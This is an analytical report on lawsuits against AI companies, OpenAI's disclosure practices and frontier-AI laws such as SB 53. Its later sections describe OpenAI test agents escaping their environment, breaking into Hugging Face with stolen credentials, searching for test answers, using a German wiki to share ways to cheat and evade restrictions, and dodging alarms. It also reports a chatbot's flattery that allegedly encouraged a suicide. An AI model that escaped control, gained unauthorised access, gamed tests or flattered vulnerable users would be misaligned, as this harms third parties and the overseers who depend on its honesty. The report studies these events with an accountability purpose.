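The first important ruling concerned Character.AI, an app that offers chatbots as companions. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, the company's two founders, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the claims proceed.

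Conway also kept the founders in the case and ruled that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google had "actual knowledge" of the harm, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents her. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide what Google knew. A Politico writer called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes. That label was premature, because the ruling only allowed the case to continue.

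In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, and his parents allege that it later encouraged his suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases, including the Raines', so that one judge could handle their shared questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among the eight cases described in the lawyers' request for coordination. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

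On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, and accuses both of negligence and of unfair and deceptive trade practices. Among other things, the state is asking the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

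Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with their own complaints on 14 October, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints contain large identical passages because the states share outside lawyers. The eight attorneys general therefore did not reach these conclusions independently.

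OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). British Columbia had sued the company the month before.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The families' central claim is design defect, meaning that the product itself is unreasonably dangerous. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They want the court to apply strict liability, under which even a careful maker can owe damages for a defective product, so OpenAI's knowledge would matter less than ChatGPT's design.

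The families also allege negligence, or ordinary carelessness. To prove this, they must show that the company could have foreseen the harm, which makes its research important evidence. The research is just as important to a claim of failure to warn, which depends on what the company knew or should have known.

The states mostly allege consumer deception. In Florida this means a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though a judge could count violations differently or impose far less.

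### The defences and where they stand

OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service. Strict liability generally applies only to products, so if Schulman agrees, the families will have to prove that the company was careless. Courts have usually treated software as a service. Conway treated Character.AI as a product, at least for claims about the app's design, but her ruling does not bind a California court. The question was still open in San Francisco at the start of December 2026.

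Even if OpenAI won that argument, it could still be liable, because service providers can be negligent too. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued the company in Illinois after a woman used ChatGPT to conduct her own lawsuit. The insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence and interfering with a contract. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* treats this as a claim against a professional service, and notes that the insurer cites ChatGPT's ability to pass the bar exam. The announcement of that result could therefore help plaintiffs hold the chatbot to a lawyer's standards.

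Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot tells people. Judge Conway was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. Other judges may rule differently, particularly where a plaintiff objects to the ideas a chatbot expressed rather than to a problem with its design, such as missing age checks.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. The protection ends when a company materially contributes to the content, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. That makes Section 230 a difficult defence for OpenAI, because ChatGPT writes its own answers, but the courts have not settled whether it applies. The question matters because companies usually invoke Section 230 to end a case before discovery. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, an analysis of the Nippon Life case,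 observes that the two cases Meta lost in March 2026 reached discovery because they concerned Meta's design choices and its statements to consumers. The plaintiffs then won with evidence they found there.

OpenAI's remaining defence is that it did not cause the harm. A woman is suing the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT how his gun worked a few minutes before opening fire. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI should have foreseen that particular crime, but a weaker one to the charge that the chatbot should not have helped.

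The parties in the suicide cases will dispute whether the person would have died anyway. Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, seem to expect this. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. Juries usually decide causation, and the San Francisco cases have not reached that stage. OpenAI has failed to stop a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

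### Evidence that anyone can read

People who sued cigarette makers had little proof of what the companies knew until leaks and court orders exposed internal files. The families suing OpenAI could start with transcripts of the conversations, and the states could start with documents on the company's website. Florida's lawyers write that they have personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and allege everything else "upon information and belief".

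The lawsuits use OpenAI's publications mainly to show that it knew of the danger. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that unsafe requests might lead the model to produce "advice on committing crimes". The Florida Attorney General concludes that the company has known for years that ChatGPT advises people on how best to commit dangerous acts. This overstates the warning, which was about what the model might do, but the passage does show that OpenAI had considered the problem.

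Florida also cites the 2025 trial in which people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Its lawyers attribute the study to the MIT Media Lab alone, but OpenAI helped run it and published its own paper on it. This complicates the state's accusation that the company concealed risks. The complaint also omits that the trial could not show whether heavy use caused the loneliness.

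The state is similarly selective with OpenAI's apology for the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users. It quotes the company's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and says Adam Raine and others used this model "to devastating effect". But by Florida's own dates, Raine died no later than 15 April, and OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. An earlier version had a similar fault, so the criticism may still apply to the chatbot he used, though OpenAI was not apologising for that version. Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed the flattery to keep people talking, but OpenAI has said it was an accident.

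Other quotations are unrelated to a hazard finding. Florida contrasts OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power with a *New Yorker* report that the team received 1 or 2 percent, mostly on the oldest chips. The report is evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Florida also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The remark makes him sound callous, but a fear of superhuman AI does not show that he knew a chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicide.

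The eight later suits use much the same method. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI of building a façade of safety from its largely abandoned non-profit status, the unfulfilled computing promise and the age rating it claimed for its app. The states also cite the company's admissions about the models that broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

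The Florida Attorney General's announcement of the state's suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accused OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings". The complaint contains more about executives overriding such warnings. It alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before Google's new model, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. An employee told reporters that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". If these allegations are true, OpenAI was reckless, but it did not hide a result. Skipping a test that might have produced an unwelcome result comes closer to the tobacco pattern, though the motive Florida describes is haste.

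### System cards as evidence

According to the Stanford Law School analysis, OpenAI's system card could hurt the company in court, because a company that publishes how it shapes and filters its model's answers will struggle to present itself as a neutral carrier of other people's words. The analysis also predicts that plaintiffs will use OpenAI's research on why language models make things up as evidence that the company could foresee false legal advice.

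The first argument relies too heavily on the system card. Section 230 has long protected websites that filter what their users post, so OpenAI can't lose that defence merely by publishing an account of its filtering. Its real difficulty is that its model composes the answers, which would be true even if it had never published a system card. The foreseeability argument is stronger, although OpenAI would have gained little by keeping quiet about a fault that every regular user has noticed.

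OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the same document served as a warning. The analysis responds that a court should focus on what the company built, regardless of what it disclosed. That is a good response in a design case. In a failure-to-warn case, a disclosure should help OpenAI, but perhaps only a little if it is in a long technical document that few ChatGPT users will open.

### Suits over the warnings themselves

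On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They want to halt further development of frontier models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups recount the companies' predictions of catastrophe and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They do not accuse the companies of playing down the danger.

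The groups quote Altman's remarks about the end of the world, a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25 percent risk of a very bad outcome. They also quote Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, so leaving this out would have exposed Anthropic to a different legal risk.

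Here the companies' candour does count against them, because their executives' statements let the groups present the danger as something the defendants have already conceded. The groups also describe a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems without permission, and they say independent experts share the companies' fears. A judge may well decide that halting an industry is a matter for legislators. Even so, the companies' lawyers will have noticed that quotations from their own executives fill the opening pages of the lawsuit.

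In an antitrust suit from September 2026, chatbot subscribers argued that AI leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, but executives who each call for a slower pace have not necessarily agreed on anything. The cigarette makers' 1953 pact not to advertise their own brands as less risky than a rival's looks much more like an agreement to limit competition. If the subscribers won, developers would have a reason to stop discussing a pause in public, though not to hide what they know about their models.

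### What OpenAI would have gained by silence

The deception claims in these lawsuits do not seem to punish candour, because OpenAI would be in no better position, and possibly a worse one, if it had published less. Florida must show that OpenAI gave false reassurances, and it cites advertisements and posts that told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. If OpenAI had repeated the warnings from its technical reports in those posts, the state would have a much weaker case.

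Florida claims that OpenAI makes "no effort" to tell the public about the dangers, yet it quotes the company's own publications about them. These only partly conflict, because the publications and the advertisements reach different people. Exxon's scientists likewise published their climate research in journals while newspaper readers saw advertisements that cast doubt on it.

Silence would have helped OpenAI more against the negligence claims. The best example is its explanation of the update that made its model flatter users, because only the company could have known that the new training signal had interfered with the old one. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, published in the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, describes how attorneys general treat that explanation as evidence of a possible consumer protection violation. On their theory, OpenAI built a product to win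 users' approval at the expense of accuracy, knew of the conflict, and released it without adequate tests. A company lawyer who read this would probably advise disclosing less after a similar failure.

But secrecy would mostly have delayed exposure. Users had noticed the flattery within hours, families already had the transcripts, and outside researchers were finding the same fault in many companies' models. Once a case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can ask for internal records of whatever the company did not publish. Silence helps the company before then, because a plaintiff with too little evidence may lose without seeing any files. It could help considerably when the harm leaves no transcript, such as a slow loss of skill among people who rely on AI at work.

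In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate implying that more than a million people a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is its most candid disclosure, and it has so far done OpenAI little harm in Florida's case. Florida's factual allegations discuss suicide at length but do not mention the estimate. The lawyers may have thought the number was better evidence about how common despair is than about ChatGPT.

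OpenAI published that estimate two months after the Raines sued, so one prominent lawsuit evidently did not deter it from publishing, and may have prompted it to show that it was taking the problem seriously. The company does not appear to have updated the figures since, while the number of suits has grown. Legal caution or a lack of interest could explain that. Nobody has produced a document in which a lawyer advises OpenAI's researchers to stop, whereas a judge found that Meta's lawyers had given its researchers such advice.

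On the present evidence, the states are mainly suing over false reassurance and broken promises, while the families are suing over the product itself. The November suit is the clearest exception. These suits won't necessarily make developers more open, because a company can remove the contradiction between its research and its advertising by changing either one. OpenAI would lose less by publishing a vaguer technical report than by telling parents in an advertisement that its chatbot might mishandle a suicidal child.

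### What discovery may yet reveal

Some of OpenAI's private papers have already come out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found the company and sued over its change from a non-profit to a business. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and the Florida Attorney General quotes material from it. In 2017 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself in his diary, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" A former director, Tasha McCauley, described a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman, who called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". This material is embarrassing, but it concerns money and management and reveals very little about what OpenAI's researchers found out about users.

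State investigators are also seeking relevant files from OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general had requested information on a wide range of topics by June 2026, and that the company said it was cooperating. In August, a group of them demanded its records on the Hugging Face break-in. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) requests all material on any internal review of the incident and on any earlier intrusion by an OpenAI model.

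The attorneys general built several of the letter's demands around phrases from OpenAI's own account. For example, the company had written that its tests prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and they asked for everything about any such test. A developer that discloses an incident in detail gives investigators a precise list of what to request. If OpenAI's account had been less detailed, the demands would have been vaguer and easier to resist. The Iowa Attorney General also announced that the coalition wanted OpenAI to preserve relevant documents and not to punish staff who report unlawful or harmful activity.

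The files could answer several questions that OpenAI's publications leave open. They might show whether the company measured distress among ChatGPT's users in the spring of 2025, when the chatbot was at its most flattering, and what rates it found. They might also explain why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the April update, and whether anyone proposed one and was turned down. OpenAI eventually added break reminders, and messages from the months before might show whether managers delayed them because they doubted the evidence, as some employees have said, or because they worried about losing users.

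If the answers show that OpenAI's private estimates match what it published, and that its staff were as surprised by the flattering update as its public account suggests, they would be strong evidence against the comparison with tobacco. Voluntary disclosure could not be as convincing, because outsiders would wonder what the company had held back.

The public may never see the files, though. Companies often ask courts to seal internal documents, and Meta's settlement with the states ended the trial in its second week. The tobacco archive exists because Minnesota's lawyers took their case to trial and a judge opened the documents to the public. OpenAI has much more money than most of the people suing it, and it could settle with them before a jury sees anything its researchers wrote.

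## How OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned of OpenAI's role in the attack without a lawsuit. Researchers had long forecast such an escape. Now that there was an outside victim, OpenAI had to decide how much to tell Hugging Face and the public.

### From the first warnings to the September updates

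Most of the dates up to 26 August come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which it published that day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After another alarm, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system and shut it down; testing resumes two days later |
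| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacts the company to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to investigate its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
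| 28 July | OpenAI adds that its models also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| 4 September | Reuters reveals an earlier incident at a German wiki; OpenAI confirms it the next day |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a policy on reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six new reports |
| 25 September | OpenAI adds that agents had sent training and test data to outside services |

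Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face about the break-in. By its own account, OpenAI did not know about it for most of that time, so the figure is a fair measure of how slowly OpenAI noticed, but not of how long it kept quiet. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

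OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. The leaders who handled the 5 July alarm did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. This looks like poor communication inside a large company. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone hid the May observation from those leaders.

### The first statement and the August report

OpenAI (2026) headed its statement of 21 July "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline did not mention that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. But in the text, OpenAI admitted that its models had used stolen credentials to look for the answers to a test, and that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

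OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The team did discover what the agents were doing in OpenAI's own network, but the company needed Hugging Face's help to confirm the link to the break-in. The statement did not mention that OpenAI had approached Hugging Face four days earlier as a worried customer. It also left out the alarms of 27 June and 5 July.

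Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way, and that the company promised a technical report the next day without giving a date. Other companies wanted to know more. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report. OpenAI contributed to it but, according to Fortune, added only seven bullet points to its own statement at the time.

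OpenAI had decent reasons to wait. It was still working out what thousands of automated actions had done, and it had already corrected itself once. Its first statement called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI said the model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release.

The August report was more damaging to OpenAI than anything Hugging Face could have published alone, because Hugging Face could not see inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI revealed the May observation and the decision to let the June test continue, and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, published an independent report the same day.

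### The German wiki

Nine days later the public learned of an incident that OpenAI had left out. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), in May the company's agents began using DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board. They exchanged tips on cheating at their tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

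Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered all this in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the company did not say what it had known or when. If the sources are right, OpenAI kept the incident from the public for at least a few weeks, but outsiders can't tell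 exactly how long.

According to the sources, officials probably knew about the wiki by 26 August. That day OpenAI published a summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In it, the company explained that agents would leave a note in some external system and others would start using it to collaborate. OpenAI illustrated this with a "hypothetical example" and did not mention the wiki, where this kind of behaviour had been seen.

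OpenAI told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This explains why the report left out the wiki, but not why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere. The report did cover an episode from 26 May even though OpenAI had no evidence connecting it to the July break-in, but that episode involved Hugging Face accounts.

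After the story appeared, OpenAI added that the wiki resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. No standard existed, and no US law required disclosure, but OpenAI had still announced the Hugging Face break-in. If it was worried about drawing unwanted attention to a small website, it could have withheld the name, as it did in the August report for an affected company it called "Organization 1".

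A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI put the two incidents in different categories. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face case mainly as a security issue, and companies have established customs for disclosing break-ins. DseWiki let the public edit its pages, so agents could fill it with messages without breaking into anything, and a security team might not have counted that as an incident. This would explain why OpenAI had no procedure for announcing it, but not a decision by officials to keep it quiet because of the Hugging Face fallout, if they made one.

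OpenAI told at least one regulator about the wiki. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from the company, but would not say when the report arrived.

### What OpenAI added in September

OpenAI published its new policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, twelve days after the Reuters story. With it came six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

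By 26 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties that its models might have affected them, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The company prioritized cases where agents might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. It also described "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's websites that the owners may have to clean up. It said it was removing user images from hosting sites.

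In July OpenAI had mentioned only "a small number of cases" at other services. That phrase referred to accounts that agents had entered with exposed credentials, whereas the September count also included other kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI had searched more of its records by then. The increase therefore isn't evidence that the July statement was false at the time. OpenAI's August assurance that customer data was unaffected applied only to the Hugging Face incident, so the user images don't contradict it. But a customer who took either statement to cover everything OpenAI's agents had been doing would have been too reassured.

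### Comparison with the tobacco practices

If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI's silence about the wiki was suppression, because the company kept a finding about a hazard from the public. It was much smaller in scale than the tobacco companies' silence about nicotine, which lasted decades and concerned a drug millions of customers took. OpenAI also admitted the omission the day after Reuters exposed it.

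Four people also told Reuters that investigators had wanted to examine the broader pattern of agents' behaviour but met resistance from others at OpenAI, including legal advisers. OpenAI's spokesperson said it was false that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". That denial does not cover resistance from anyone outside the legal team, and it refers to one incident, whereas the investigators reportedly wanted to study many.

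If OpenAI's lawyers discouraged a wider search, they acted much like Meta's lawyers, who a judge found had advised researchers to limit their work. However, the judge had read Meta's documents, while the account of OpenAI's lawyers depends on unnamed sources. Any resistance also did not prevent a wide search. By the time of its August report, OpenAI had examined millions of test and training runs for signs of misbehaviour.

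There is little sign of distraction research. OpenAI's July statement drew attention to the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to them, so it was partly an advertisement, like Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. But OpenAI also discussed the two subjects it would have had most reason to avoid, writing that it needed to improve its models' alignment and its own monitoring.

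OpenAI is not known to have denied in public what its staff accepted in private, though it was sometimes evasive. Before the wiki story appeared, its spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond meaningfully to research it had not been allowed to read. That was a reasonable complaint about the findings, but officials who had known about the wiki for weeks could have said that they knew without reading the research. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face break-in, he and a colleague, Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer. A refusal leaves Congress uninformed, but it is less serious than the tobacco executives' 1994 testimony that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

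### Whether OpenAI had a choice

OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face break-in secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), where it described a log of more than 17,000 events and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible. But when the companies shared their findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. It would probably have worked out that the model was OpenAI's. Even if it hadn't, OpenAI now needed Hugging Face to stay silent, and Hugging Face had published its own security failure within days.

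OpenAI still deserves some credit for acting quickly. It contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before it had established that they came from the same attack, and it made a public disclosure about a day later. Delangue said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the speed is weak evidence of openness, because Hugging Face could have named OpenAI at any time.

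OpenAI's disclosures about events that only it could see are more informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, credits it with "virtuously" disclosing alignment problems in another internal model on 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the break-in. OpenAI also deserves credit for including the missed warnings in its August report. By then it was under pressure from its industry, Congress and state attorneys general who wanted its records, but it could have left the warnings out and waited for others to find them.

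The DseWiki incident is evidence on the other side, because OpenAI's handling of the two incidents is what one would expect from a company that disclosed only what others were about to reveal. Both incidents happened within a few months of each other and involved agents looking for ways to cheat on tests. Hugging Face had a security team, a log of the attack and a blog, and OpenAI announced its part in that break-in within about a day of learning of it. DseWiki was almost abandoned, and OpenAI confirmed that incident only after outsiders had published their findings.

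But so would a company that disclosed its most serious incidents first, since breaking into another company's systems is much worse than filling an old wiki with notes. Telling the two explanations apart would require a serious incident that outsiders could not detect, and they would learn of one only if OpenAI or its staff told them. The September notifications help a little, because each organisation that OpenAI contacts can publish its own account. But OpenAI's public summaries omit the names, so nobody else can check whether it has contacted everyone its agents affected.

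## Disclosure laws and whistleblower protections

US law apparently didn't require OpenAI to report any of its agents' break-ins, so the company could choose how much to reveal about them. Skeptics of the tobacco comparison still consider the law an important difference between the industries. Several governments now require AI developers to publish some of what they learn about their models' dangers, and California protects some employees who report a danger.

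In the 1950s and 1960s, no law required cigarette makers to publish their research, show it to officials or tell anyone about unfavorable results. Deceptive advertising was already illegal, and from 1966 every packet sold in the United States had to carry a health warning, but the warning stated the government's conclusion and did not disclose what the companies knew.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the act's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

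Nearly everything in the act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
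- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework for these risks and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An ordinary system card meets this requirement if it contains this information. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

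The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are "quietly walking back" their commitments, KQED reports. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic was therefore free to drop its promise to pause training, but it had to publish the change and explain it.

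Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office receives these reports through a confidential portal, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents, without naming the companies.

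The rule closest to the tobacco case bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company would struggle to use that exemption if the state obtained internal files that contradicted its reassurances.

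The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as large. Judge Kessler fined Philip Morris nearly three times that maximum for failing to preserve documents.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that legislators risk locking in bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The act therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials a way to check it. Singer and colleagues concede that California still needs to strengthen the checking. An earlier draft of the act would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the legislature dropped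 them.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. The amendments brought the act close to SB 53, and it now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator received broad powers to write and enforce rules. Those powers could matter more than any single requirement, because the regulator can ask for more detail without waiting for a new law. Illinois has enacted a similar act.

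The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce a systemic risk. European officials can therefore learn much more than Californian officials without the public learning more. The AI Act has no equivalent of SB 53's ban on misleading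 the public about catastrophic risk, though the European Commission can fine developers that give the Commission false information.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
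| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's original penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Only the European fines are large enough to worry a company the size of Google.

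### The attempt to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts.

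An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override SB 53, and the act provides that it gives way to federal law. Anthropic's draft bill and its main rival in Congress would both override it, but neither has passed. SB 53 therefore remains in force as of December 2026, but developers have to plan for the possibility that it will not last.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

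The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of these laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at the research group LawAI, analyses the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or a realised catastrophe, and nobody was hurt in the break-in.

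The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met. OpenAI had been testing whether its models could hack, but not whether they would attack a real company. The last condition was the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was small and far from catastrophic.

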